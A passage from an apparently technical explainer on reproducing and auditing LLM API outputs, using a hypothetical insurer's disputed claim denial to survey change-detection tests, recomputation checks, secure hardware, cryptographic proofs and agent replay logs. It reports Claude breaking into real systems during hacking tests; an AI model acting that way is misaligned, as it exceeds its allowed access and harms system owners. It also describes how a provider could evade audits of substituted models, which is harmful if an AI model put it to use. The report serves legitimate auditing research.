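They first called this "overnight drift", as if the provider had changed something between the two runs. To check, they sent the 100 requests five times on each of two days. Median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, so waiting overnight made no measurable difference. A second round over five more days gave almost the same result. An insurer that blames an update for a different answer the next day could be making the same mistake, so methods for detecting updates need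 statistical tests that tolerate noise.

An insurer that needs only "approve" or "deny" would probably see fewer reversals than the 22% failure rate suggests. A ranking of ten items fails to match if two neighbours swap places, and Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks made near-ties unusually common. The judge's top choice matched in 95 of the 100 requests, though five reversals in 100 would still be a lot for a claims department.

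Other providers were no better at exact repetition. Zhu and Zhang sent the same set of requests to four of them:

| Model | Median agreement within a day | System fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 87.9% | One constant value |
| gpt-4.1 | 85.0% | 19 values in one day |
| qwen3.7-plus | 77.5% | None |
| mistral-small-2603 | 74.0% | None |

For gpt-4.1, rankings agreed 85.4% of the time when their fingerprints matched and 88.4% when the fingerprints differed, so the fingerprint didn't help predict agreement. DeepSeek's fingerprint, which included a build, a date and the numerical precision, never changed, yet the model still gave different rankings for identical requests. According to Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek built batch-invariant software into the training of its V4 models, but its API did not return exact repeats.

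The providers' documentation was also unreliable. Some APIs rejected parameters documented as ignored, and one reasoning model exceeded a supposedly hard limit on output length 39-fold. Another provider rejected a temperature of 0 and accepted only 0.6.

Zhu and Zhang also ran the 100 requests on an open-weight model on a server they controlled, using vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which is meant to prevent server load from affecting the output. When the server was handling no other requests, 98.7% of the well-formed rankings matched. When it was handling eight other streams of requests at the same time, agreement fell to 89.3%, about as low as on the commercial services.

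This result comes from one model on one server running vLLM 0.11.0, a much older version than the 0.28.0 that passed Qin and colleagues' tests on Llama. A newer version might have done better. The result is still a good reason to test a deterministic system under realistic load before relying on it. It also shows that load alone can cause as much variation as Zhu and Zhang saw on the commercial services, though they don't conclude that load was the cause there.

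### Three levels of auditability

Zhu and Zhang propose that anyone who reports a test of a model should also report how precisely they can identify it, using three levels:

| Level | What the user can identify | What the user can claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Only the model name | How the service behaved during the test |
| L1 | A snapshot pinned by the provider | The weights stay the same, but answers may still vary |
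| L2 | The hash of self-hosted weights, with batch-invariant software and fixed hardware and software versions | Answers repeat far more reliably, but this needs checking under load |

The insurer would reach L1 with a pinned snapshot. L2 requires a model whose weights the insurer holds, which rules out the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The scale leaves out an option between the two, in which a provider could keep a complete deployment unchanged, serve it deterministically and re-run disputed requests on it without releasing the weights. Xin and colleagues note that anyone with the same deployment and settings could then repeat a request and check the output bit for bit. This arrangement would be more useful to the insurer's customer than a pinned model name. None of the four services that Zhu and Zhang tested offered anything similar.

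### A fifty-step agent

Small differences add up quickly in an agent. Suppose that each step of an agent's work has a 99% chance of coming out the same when someone runs it again. For a run of 50 steps, the chance that all of them repeat is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. The steps don't have to be independent for this to hold. It is enough that each step has a 99% chance of repeating when all the earlier ones have. Once a step differs, the run has already failed to repeat, whatever happens afterwards.

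A 50-step run would repeat in full about 95% of the time if each step repeated 99.9% of the time, but only about 8% of the time at 95% per step. The insurer's agent, which makes a dozen requests per claim, would repeat in full on about 89% of claims at 99% per step. For the 50-step run to repeat 99% of the time, each step would have to repeat about 99.98% of the time.

Two runs that differ somewhere may still reach the same decision, as they did on most of Xin and colleagues' mathematics problems. But agents also act along the way, so a small difference in wording can leave two runs working from different evidence from then on, for example if one looks up the customer's earlier claims and the other doesn't. Replaying recorded outputs avoids this because it doesn't run the model again.

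### What a repeatable answer can't establish

Qin and colleagues note that a system can meet their definition of determinism while producing the wrong output every time. For example, DeepSeek's model answered one of Zhu and Zhang's requests with a ranking in the wrong format in all ten rounds over two days, and the replies were identical to the byte.

Repeatability can also hide how uncertain a decision was. If a model gives "deny" a probability of 51% and "approve" 49%, a deterministic server at temperature 0 will deny the claim every time. The insurer could truthfully tell the ombudsman that the system gave the same verdict in 100 out of 100 tests, and the ombudsman might conclude that the claim was clear-cut. Sampling at temperature 1 would show the uncertainty better, because about half of the answers would be approvals.

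An answer that repeats for one exact prompt may still change when the prompt is reworded. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) used language models to label business texts and found that minor choices, such as the phrasing of the prompt or the choice of model, could shift the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They advise against relying on such labels for high-stakes judgements about individuals, such as hiring. If a customer's claim fails only because the insurer wrote "assess" rather than "review" in its instructions, the customer has a fair complaint, even if the system repeats the denial every time. Repeating the denial doesn't explain it either, because the second letter gives the same reason as the first and no new evidence about what caused the decision.

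CoRun also guarantees identical answers only if the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among chips all stay the same. A provider that moved to newer chips in June could therefore get different answers from the same model. To reproduce its March denial in October, the insurer would need the provider to have run the model deterministically in March and kept that whole system available since.

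## Detecting a change and proving which model answered

The insurer would need the provider's help to reproduce the March denial, but it may not need that help to find out whether the system has changed since then. Anyone who can send requests to a model can compare its answers on two dates, and researchers have made such comparisons very cheap since 2024. Proving which model gave a particular answer is harder, and all the known methods require something from the provider.

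### Comparing two sets of answers

Because an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request, a tester has to compare sets of answers rather than single ones. The tester collects one sample of answers in March, from a distribution *P*, and another in October, from a distribution *Q*, then checks whether the samples differ more than they plausibly would if *P* = *Q*.

One way to check for a change is a *permutation test*. The tester measures the gap between the two samples, then mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and measures the gap again. The tester repeats the random split many times. If only 1% of the splits give a gap as large as the real one, the result is significant at the 1% level. At that level, the test raises a false alarm on about 1% of unchanged models. The test's *power* is the share of changed models it detects.

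The tester needs a sample of the model's outputs from March. If the weights are public, anyone can produce one later by running them. If the model is closed, an insurer that starts testing when the complaint arrives in October is too late to learn anything about March.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed such a test for language models. It needs only the text of the answers. The tester takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. Leaving out a scaling factor, the statistic is

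```
gap = average matches between two March answers
    + average matches between two October answers
    - 2 x average matches between a March and an October answer
```

Suppose two March answers match on 12 of 50 tokens on average, two October answers also match on 12, and a mixed pair, with one answer from each month, matches on only 9. The gap is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If nothing had changed, mixed pairs would also match on about 12 tokens, and the gap would be near zero.

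With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of open models, such as copies with lower numerical precision. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 *endpoints* (an endpoint is one model as one company serves it) offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together AI's endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company.

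The same approach works for an agent's actions. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often an agent chooses each available tool in a set of standard situations. For the insurer's agent, a change in how often it looks up earlier claims might matter more than a change in its wording.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

From text alone, a tester needs many outputs to notice a small shift in a model's token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) instead used the log-probabilities that some APIs return with each token. They sent the letter "x", requested one token of output and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.

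Numerical noise makes these values fluctuate between identical requests, so the method compares averages. For each token, the tester takes the absolute difference between its mean log-probabilities in the two samples. The test statistic is the average of these differences over all tokens, and a permutation test gives its significance.

The method could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, was harder to detect. After one training step on a small Qwen model, LoRA had changed the weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. Anthropic listed parameter-efficient fine-tuning among the possible hidden limits on Fable 5, and a limit of that kind could be among the hardest changes to notice.

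The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints on OpenRouter that answered a test request, 164 (23%) returned them. A provider can also block the cheapest version of the test by setting a minimum output length. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter.

### Border inputs

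*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for model changes that needs few tokens and works on APIs that return only text. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable first token. Even at a temperature of 0, repeated requests return sometimes one token and sometimes the other because of rounding. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the API then returns the same token every time.

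Low temperature makes such prompts very sensitive to small changes in the model. If two tokens' raw scores differ by *d*, the odds between them at temperature *T* are *e* raised to the power *d*/*T*. The odds are even at an exact tie, but if an update moves one of the scores by 0.01, the odds at a temperature of 0.001 become *e*¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. With an ordinary prompt, one token already leads by a wide margin, so the same update makes no visible difference.

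To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The tester then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, and later three new answers to each. The tester compares the two samples using the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares in each sample, and averages it over the five prompts. If the reference answers split evenly between two tokens and the new ones are all the same, the distance is 0.5. Three new answers to one evenly split prompt will all match by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts at once only about once in 1,000 checks.

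The table compares the three methods on small open models that the researchers altered by fine-tuning, adding noise or deleting weights. AUC is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would get 0.5.

| Method | What the API must return | Yearly cost of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
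| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | The first token, at temperature 0 | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The last row comes from a later experiment with more models, so the gap between 0.92 and 0.90 means little. The $0.14 covers only one request an hour, and a full comparison uses requests from many hours. Overlapping teams designed the benchmark and the two methods that did best on it, but the difference in cost is too large for that overlap to explain.

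Neither cheap method works as designed on GPT-6 Astra, which returns no log-probabilities and accepts no custom temperature. Hidden reasoning also interferes with testing. Chauvin and colleagues couldn't test OpenAI's open-weight models on Amazon Bedrock because the API didn't show the first generated token.

### 37 suspected changes in four months

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to check 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two of the 37 appeared on both a free and a paid version of the same model, so there may have been slightly fewer separate events.

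They asked some providers about changes they had noticed early on. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None confirmed or denied a particular change, so the 37 remain statistical findings without an independent check.

Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public. This is partly because OpenAI, xAI and Azure accounted for only about a quarter of the monitoring time, and the other providers mainly serve open-weight models. Relative to monitoring time, suspected changes were still about four times as frequent at the other providers, but this comparison is rough because OpenAI, xAI and Azure had only three.

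The study found no changes among OpenAI's 19 endpoints. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, but the study reported only large shifts, and such changes may have been too small to count.

The border-input method also found changes on commercial services. Of 131 endpoints covering 78 models, 78% had at least one border input. In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The rate in the log-probability study was 0.86, but the two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds. Hourly monitoring at these endpoints' prices would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

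Together AI's changelog confirmed one of the eight. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes the redirect as silent "though with a public announcement". The update was not silent, because Together AI published the models' names and the date. A customer who didn't read the changelog would still have missed it, but the test would have detected it.

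### Seven false alarms a month

A significance level that is reasonable for one test produces far too many alarms when a tester repeats it every hour. A 30-day month has 720 hours, and

720 × 0.01 = 7.2

so an hourly test at the 1% level raises about seven false alarms a month on an endpoint that never changes. Over all the monitoring time in the log-probability study, it would have raised about 3,700, a hundred times the number of changes the study reported.

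Chauvin and colleagues avoided this with a much stricter rule. They compared each day's average with the previous day's and reported a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean and large in absolute terms. Such a strict rule misses small changes.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead accumulates evidence with *e-values*. An e-value is a score whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. The tester multiplies the scores as they come in. On an unchanged system, the running product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the tester checks it.

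The insurer could use a simpler method, a weekly test at the 1% level. This gives a false alarm about once every two years, and the insurer can repeat the test with fresh samples before it complains to the provider.

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm doesn't show what caused the change, because new weights, a longer system prompt and a move to different chips can all shift the same probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues did not try to distinguish these causes. They argue that a provider should disclose any change that systematically affects outputs, whatever caused it.

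An alarm is also weak evidence that anything important has changed. One of the 37 suspected changes, on the provider Chutes, altered the tokens' text but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. To learn whether a change affects claims, the insurer has to run a set of saved claims through the model before and after the change.

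The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. The letter "x" will not trigger a safety filter for dangerous biology, so a tester who sends nothing else can't notice a change to that filter. Faults that affect few requests are also hard to catch by probing. When Anthropic's routing error began, at a rate of 0.8%, an hourly probe would have reached a wrong server about once every five days.

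### A provider that tries to hide a substitution

The tests described so far assume that the provider treats the tester like any other customer. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) considered a provider that advertises one model, secretly serves a cheaper one and tries to avoid detection.

Most methods could not detect a switch to lower numerical precision. Software trained to recognise a model's style distinguished 8-bit versions from the originals only 49% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored nearly the same at 8 bits (77.8%) as at full precision (78.2%). Asking the model to identify itself worked no better. The answers usually included the right family name but rarely the size or precision, and a system prompt could often make them false.

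Model equality testing did worse here than in its original evaluation. Its detection rate for 8-bit versions of smaller models stayed below 20%. Gao and colleagues reported 77.4%, but that was a median over several kinds of alteration, some of them easier to detect. With larger models, a provider could hide the substitution by sending only a fifth of requests to the 8-bit version, which lowered the detection rate to about 5%, the same as the test's false-alarm rate.

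A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the genuine model. The cheap methods are especially vulnerable to this because they send requests that few real customers would, such as the letter "x" every hour. Chauvin and colleagues respond that being caught doing this would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method works reliably against a determined provider. Log-probabilities give the strongest signal, but an auditor needs a copy of the advertised model to check them against it. Most changes that customers of closed models have encountered were announced updates or honest mistakes, and outside tests are well suited to finding those. Such tests can't settle a case in which the ombudsman suspects the provider of lying.

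### Checking an answer by recomputing it

Someone with access to the model's weights, the complete input and the answer can check whether the model would have written that answer. The check has to tolerate small differences because numerical noise makes exact comparison fail. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check, called Token-DiFR.

It makes use of the way serving software commonly samples. The software adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each token's raw score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same weights, settings and seed gets the same random numbers and therefore almost the same totals. For each token in the answer, the check is

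```
gap = highest total - total of the token in the answer
```

The gap is zero when the verifier would have picked the same token, which happened for more than 98% of tokens on an honest system. Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "deny" and 7.30 for "approve", but the provider's answer has "approve". Rounding could easily explain this gap of 0.01, but it could not explain a gap of 2.5.

The check needs only a single pass over the finished text, which is much faster than generating it. It reliably identified a 4-bit version of a model within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the attention cache at 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the provider and the verifier used different chips, the standard check could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one of the three models.

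Other checks use the model's internal activity. With TOPLOC, the provider saves a compressed record of the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, and the verifier recomputes them. Activation-DiFR, from the same paper as Token-DiFR, compresses the activity differently and can identify a 4-bit model from two tokens. To detect the 8-bit cache on Llama 3.1 8B with an AUC of 0.999, TOPLOC needed about 0.6 bytes of extra data per token and Activation-DiFR about 0.3. With mismatched chips and another model, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token and Activation-DiFR about 7.

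These records show that the text and the model's activity match, but not that the model generated the text. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a provider could write any text, run it through the genuine model and save a perfect record of the activity. Token-DiFR closes this gap by also checking the sampling.

For a disputed claim, recomputation has an advantage over trying to reproduce the denial, because the verifier only has to check the choices in the March letter and doesn't need October's system to make them again. But someone must have kept the March weights, the seed and the complete input, including any text the provider added. With a closed model, only the provider or an auditor it admits could run the check.

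A customer can already check whether a host is serving the genuine open-weight model at temperature 0, where sampling needs no seed. But a dishonest host could serve the genuine model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at every other setting.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run software in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area whose contents even the machine's operator can't read or alter. *Attestation* lets a customer check which software is running there before sending a request. When the software starts, the hardware calculates a *measurement*, a hash of what it has loaded, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer can then verify the signature and compare the measurement with the expected value.

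Confidential computing can now run with little slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured throughput losses of 1% to 3% on B200 chips with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with some standard configurations. Both work for Confidential.ai, and they did not examine the security of the hardware or the overhead of attestation itself. On the older H100, Chrapek and Copik (2025) found a loss of 4% to 8% in *Confidential LLM Inference*, and Cai and colleagues found about 3% for a small model handling 64 requests at once.

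A valid signature proves only that software with a certain hash was loaded. Someone still has to establish that the hash belongs to the model in the published safety tests, and no provider's public documentation currently makes that possible. The serving software has to be open to inspection, or the customer has to trust whoever inspected it. Many providers couldn't use attestation for all their traffic. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that attestation built on NVIDIA's secure GPUs does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, both of which Anthropic has also used for Claude.

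Physical access is another weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker inserts a device between a computer and its memory to extract secrets. Intel (2025) considers such attacks outside the scope of its protection. Guarded data centres keep most attackers away from the machines, but that helps less if the company under suspicion owns the data centre.

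### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the provider supplies a proof that a model with those weights produced the answer, and anyone can check this proof on an ordinary computer. A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

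Making these proofs now takes far less work, though older estimates still circulate. Karvonen and colleagues cite 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM, a 2024 system. That figure comes from multiplying zkLLM's 803 seconds on a 13-billion-parameter model by 2,000. But *Sable* (2026) gives zkLLM's proving time as 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token, so the 803 seconds already covered about 2,000 tokens, and the proof would take about 13 minutes.

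*Sable*'s own system needs 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per active parameter and token, or about 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens on a 32-billion-parameter model. Faster hardware accounts for part of the gain. The system doesn't yet hide the model's weights, so a provider of closed models could not use it. FlashProve does hide them and needs 0.56 picoseconds. Even at that speed, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to process the same text, according to Song.

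A deeper problem is that most of these systems prove a calculation in whole numbers, while commercial servers use floating-point arithmetic, and the two can produce different text. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which extends sampled proofs to models with 70 billion parameters, acknowledges that proving a whole-number rerun is no evidence that the original floating-point run took place. An honest provider might therefore be unable to prove that its servers produced the denial letter.

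Some newer designs keep the floating-point calculation and check that it stays within a tolerance. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor selects a few answers, and the provider proves how far the model's scores on them differed from those of the committed full-precision model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the provider's work to milliseconds by opening only one path through the network for inspection. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

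*FlashProve-Next* comes closest to what the insurer's customer would need. The provider commits to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule, serves requests normally and later proves randomly selected parts of the computation. If a provider skipped a share *s* of the work, the chance of passing *k* random checks would be (1 − *s*)ᵏ. The default settings guarantee detection only if the provider breaks the rules on at least half the computation or half the tokens, so it could substitute 49% of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% would multiply the proving work by about 6.6.

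The system is still far from commercial use. Song, an independent researcher, needed about seven and a half minutes of GPU time to generate a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Checking a proof takes about ten milliseconds.

### System prompts and filters

Even a perfect proof of the weights would leave out much of the served system. The methods differ in how much of the rest they can cover:

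| Method | Hidden system prompt | Safety filters |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Covered if the verifier receives the full prompt | Not covered |
| Secure hardware | Covered if the prompt is part of the measured software | Covered if the filter runs inside the secure environment |
| *FlashProve-Next* | Covered without revealing the prompt | Separate classifiers are outside its first version |

A provider could also sign a receipt for each request and answer. *AEX* (2026) proposes such receipts for existing APIs and states that they do not prove which weights ran or that there was no hidden prompt. Song dismisses receipts as statements by the party under suspicion. That objection is fair if the provider is cheating, but a signed receipt would still stop the provider from changing its account later and the insurer from altering the letter. It would also cost far less than any of the proofs.

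If the provider had committed to its hidden prompt in both March and October, the ombudsman could find out without reading the prompt whether it had changed, but not whether it treated customers fairly.

Filters are harder to cover because they are often separate models, and one that lets a request through leaves no trace in the answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses secure hardware to attest that a particular filter processed an agent's response. In one version, the signed record omits the user's input. With that record, an insurer could show that the filter checked the denial letter, but not which claim file the agent read before writing it.

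## Reconstructing a past agent decision

In October the insurer can't obtain a proof of which model wrote the March letter, because nobody created one at the time. It has to work from whatever records it saved, which it can use in several ways.

*Reading the record* means going through the saved inputs, outputs and tool results to find out what happened, including which documents the agent read, what it looked up and who approved the letter.

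*Replay* means re-running the agent's software with the recorded model outputs and tool results, without running the model itself. It shows whether the insurer's own software turns those outputs into the letter the customer received. If the model's recorded verdict was "approve" and the replay still ends in a denial, the software is at fault. If the verdict was "deny", the replay will normally end in a denial whether the model had good reasons, bad reasons or an unlucky random draw, so replay can't show why the model chose that verdict.

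*Resampling*, or sending the recorded input to a model many times, answers how often the system served today would deny the claim.

Engineers also use "replay" for methods that don't reproduce a past run exactly. Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out in *NovaFabric* (2026) that the "time travel" feature in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, resumes a run from a saved point with a live model, which may then give different answers. *Good to Go* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's first run of a routine task, then repeats the steps with new values and no model calls to save money. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) also records tasks so that agents can reuse the experience, and does not aim for an exact repeat. Such systems may make the insurer's agent cheaper to run, but they don't reconstruct a particular decision.

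### The minimum record

To answer the ombudsman, the insurer would need at least the following, covering every request the agent made on the claim:

| Saved item | Question the insurer can't answer without it |
|---|---|
| Full rendered prompt | What did the model read about this claim? |
| Tool definitions | What could the agent have looked up or done? |
| Tool calls and results | What did the agent look up, and what came back in March? |
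| Retrieved documents | Which version of the policy wording did the agent use? |
| Settings | How much randomness and reasoning did the insurer request? |
| Model identifier in the response | Did the provider report a different model from the one requested? |
| Time of each request | Which announced updates and known faults could have affected it? |
| Complete raw output | Does the letter match what the model generated, and did a filter or substitute model step in? |
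| Harness version | Which code turned the output into a letter? |
| Human approvals | Did anyone check the denial, and what did they see? |

A *rendered* prompt is the final text that the harness sends after filling in its template. Only this text shows which facts the model received. Saving the template and the claim number isn't enough, because the harness may have shortened or omitted a document, or compacted a long history.

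The insurer also has to save tool results in full. By default, NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for agents, keeps only a hash of the results from some kinds of tools. With a hash, the insurer can at best confirm that a document it finds in October is the one the agent read. If it can't find the document, it can't recover the contents from the hash or give them to the agent in a replay.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that update their own memory, skills or workflows as they work. Suppose the claims agent had noted in January that a certain plumber's reports were unreliable, which might explain the March denial. The rendered prompt would show the note if the harness had inserted it, but not which earlier claim had led the agent to write it, so the insurer would also need a dated copy of the agent's memory.

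The record of a human approval should include what the approver saw on screen. If a claims handler clicked "approve" under a one-line summary, the ombudsman would want to know that the handler did not review the plumber's report.

### Traces, signatures and missing entries

Many agent tools already produce *traces*, which are timed records of each step in a program's work. These tools have largely settled on OpenTelemetry, an open standard. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to fields such as the model requested and the model named in the response, so an auditor can read traces from different agents without learning a new format for each. However, the conventions make recording the text of prompts and answers optional, so an insurer that kept the defaults might have a precise timeline of the March claim but no record of the text the model received.

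An ordinary trace also doesn't show whether someone changed it later. Seyedkazemi Ardebili checked the documentation of eleven tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that made stored traces *tamper-evident*, meaning that later changes can be detected. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has an interest in finding this gap, having developed NovaFabric, which does offer the feature, but anyone can check the public documentation.

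In a simple tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing the March entry breaks every later link. An insurer that controls the whole log could still recompute all the hashes. To rule this out, someone outside the company has to hold or sign a recent hash.

NovaFabric combines several kinds of proof, which an October 2026 technical report, also titled *NovaFabric*, describes along with their limits:

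| Proof | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Someone with a particular key signed this exact record | Who holds the key |
| Timestamp | The record existed by a certain time | Whether the issuer of the timestamp is trustworthy |
| Entry in an append-only log | The record's position among the others | Whether the owner rebuilt the whole log, unless an outsider has a copy |

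Anyone can set up a timestamp authority and sign whatever time they like, so the software marks a timestamp as "unanchored" unless it traces back to an authority that the person checking it has chosen to trust. If the insurer had obtained a timestamp from an independent authority in March, the ombudsman could be confident that nobody had rewritten the file after the complaint.

A record with valid proofs can still be false. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it. Sealed records can also contain honest mistakes. Earlier versions of NovaFabric counted network retries as separate model calls, and records sealed then still contain the inflated counts.

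The proofs also don't show that the record is complete. In a test of ten scenarios, NovaFabric recorded every expected model call and every call made through MCP, a common standard for connecting tools. But its records were only 65% complete on average, because it didn't yet capture some other kinds of event. If the recorder fails, NovaFabric lets the agent carry on and logs the failure separately. That is sensible for a coding assistant, but it would be safer for an insurer to hold back a denial until the record is complete.

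Anthropic missed an incident in its own logs because its first search didn't cover all the relevant transcripts. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the set in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no more cases of similar severity.

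### What a replay can test

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a recorder that saves the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing choice an agent makes, along with details such as the model version and sampling settings. In a full replay, every call and choice returns its recorded output, so the test covers only the ordinary code between them. In a *cut-point replay*, the developer runs some calls and choices live with new code and uses the recorded outputs for the rest.

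Chawla and Koul tested a case in which a user asked for a trade worth about $1,000, but the agent's tool sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. They then fed the model's recorded order into a corrected version of the tool, which blocked the sale. A replay that reused every recorded output, including the tool's, could not have tested the correction because the tool would not have run.

The insurer could use a cut-point replay to test whether a new rule, such as sending every slow-leak denial to a human, would have stopped the March letter. The result would help the ombudsman judge whether the insurer had reasonable safeguards, even if nobody can explain the model's output.

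However, one recording covers only one path through the software. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, and their tests caught 51 of them, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. No test built from these recordings could catch another 110, because those changes did not alter the tool's behaviour on the recorded input. A rule that would have stopped the March letter might therefore fail on the next claim. The study covers six short incidents with simulated models, so it provides no evidence about how a live model would respond to the new code.

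A replay also has to handle requests that have no saved result, such as when the new harness looks up an earlier claim that the March version never requested. Chronicle stops if the software makes a recorded call more or fewer times than before, though it can miss a change in the order of calls. By default, NovaFabric stops whenever a call has no recorded answer or a recorded answer goes unused. Stopping is the right choice when the replay will serve as evidence, because a made-up answer would produce a decision that the original agent never made.

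It can also make replays fail often. NovaFabric made no live model calls in any of ten test scenarios, but eight of ten workloads that used tools didn't finish because it couldn't yet supply their recorded tool results. The October version can supply many of them, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili hasn't yet repeated the evaluation with it.

A replay that runs to completion also repeats the model's mistakes. In *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025) used a dated snapshot of GPT-4o mini to extract the cause of injury from 3,000 synthetic workers' compensation claims. They saved the raw outputs so that others could repeat the later analysis exactly. In a sample of 100 claims that they labelled by hand, 83% of the extracted causes fell into the right category. Anyone who re-runs the analysis from the saved outputs will get the same cost predictions,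 based on the same extracted causes, including the wrong ones.

### 300 runs without a denial

Suppose the insurer sends the recorded March input to the model 300 times in October and gets no denials. If the true denial rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no denials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

```
(1 - p)^300 = 0.05
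p = 1 - 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099
```

so the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the denial rate is below about 1%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of runs. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a denial.

The limit applies only to October's system. The 300 runs can't show whether the March system denied most claims like this one and an update later fixed the problem, or whether nothing changed and the customer was unlucky. Even at a denial rate of 0.9%, about 18 of 2,000 customers with equally strong claims would be denied.

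The runs also have to be independent. If the insurer sends all 300 requests within a minute, they may reach servers in the same condition. Sending them as separate conversations over several days would give a better estimate.

With an agent, the result also depends on where the new runs begin. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) restores the exact state before a chosen step, lets the model choose again and continues the run, repeating this many times. If the model chooses again at an early step, it also makes all the later choices again. Suppose the claims agent wrote halfway through that the pipe had "clearly leaked for months". Runs that begin after this sentence might all end in denials, while runs from the start might often end in approvals. The insurer should report both rates, since the customer would otherwise see only the one that suits the insurer.

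The data available to the agent's tools may also have changed. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that using a live tool on changed data answers a different question from using a frozen tool response. If the plumber filed a corrected report in June, an October run with live tools tests whether the claim deserves payment on current evidence. The customer may care most about that, but to test whether the March decision was reasonable on the evidence available then, the insurer has to supply the March tool results. If the agent requests something during the rerun that the March agent never looked up, the insurer has to end the run or simulate an answer, and it should report how often it did either.

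### AISI's July 2026 incident

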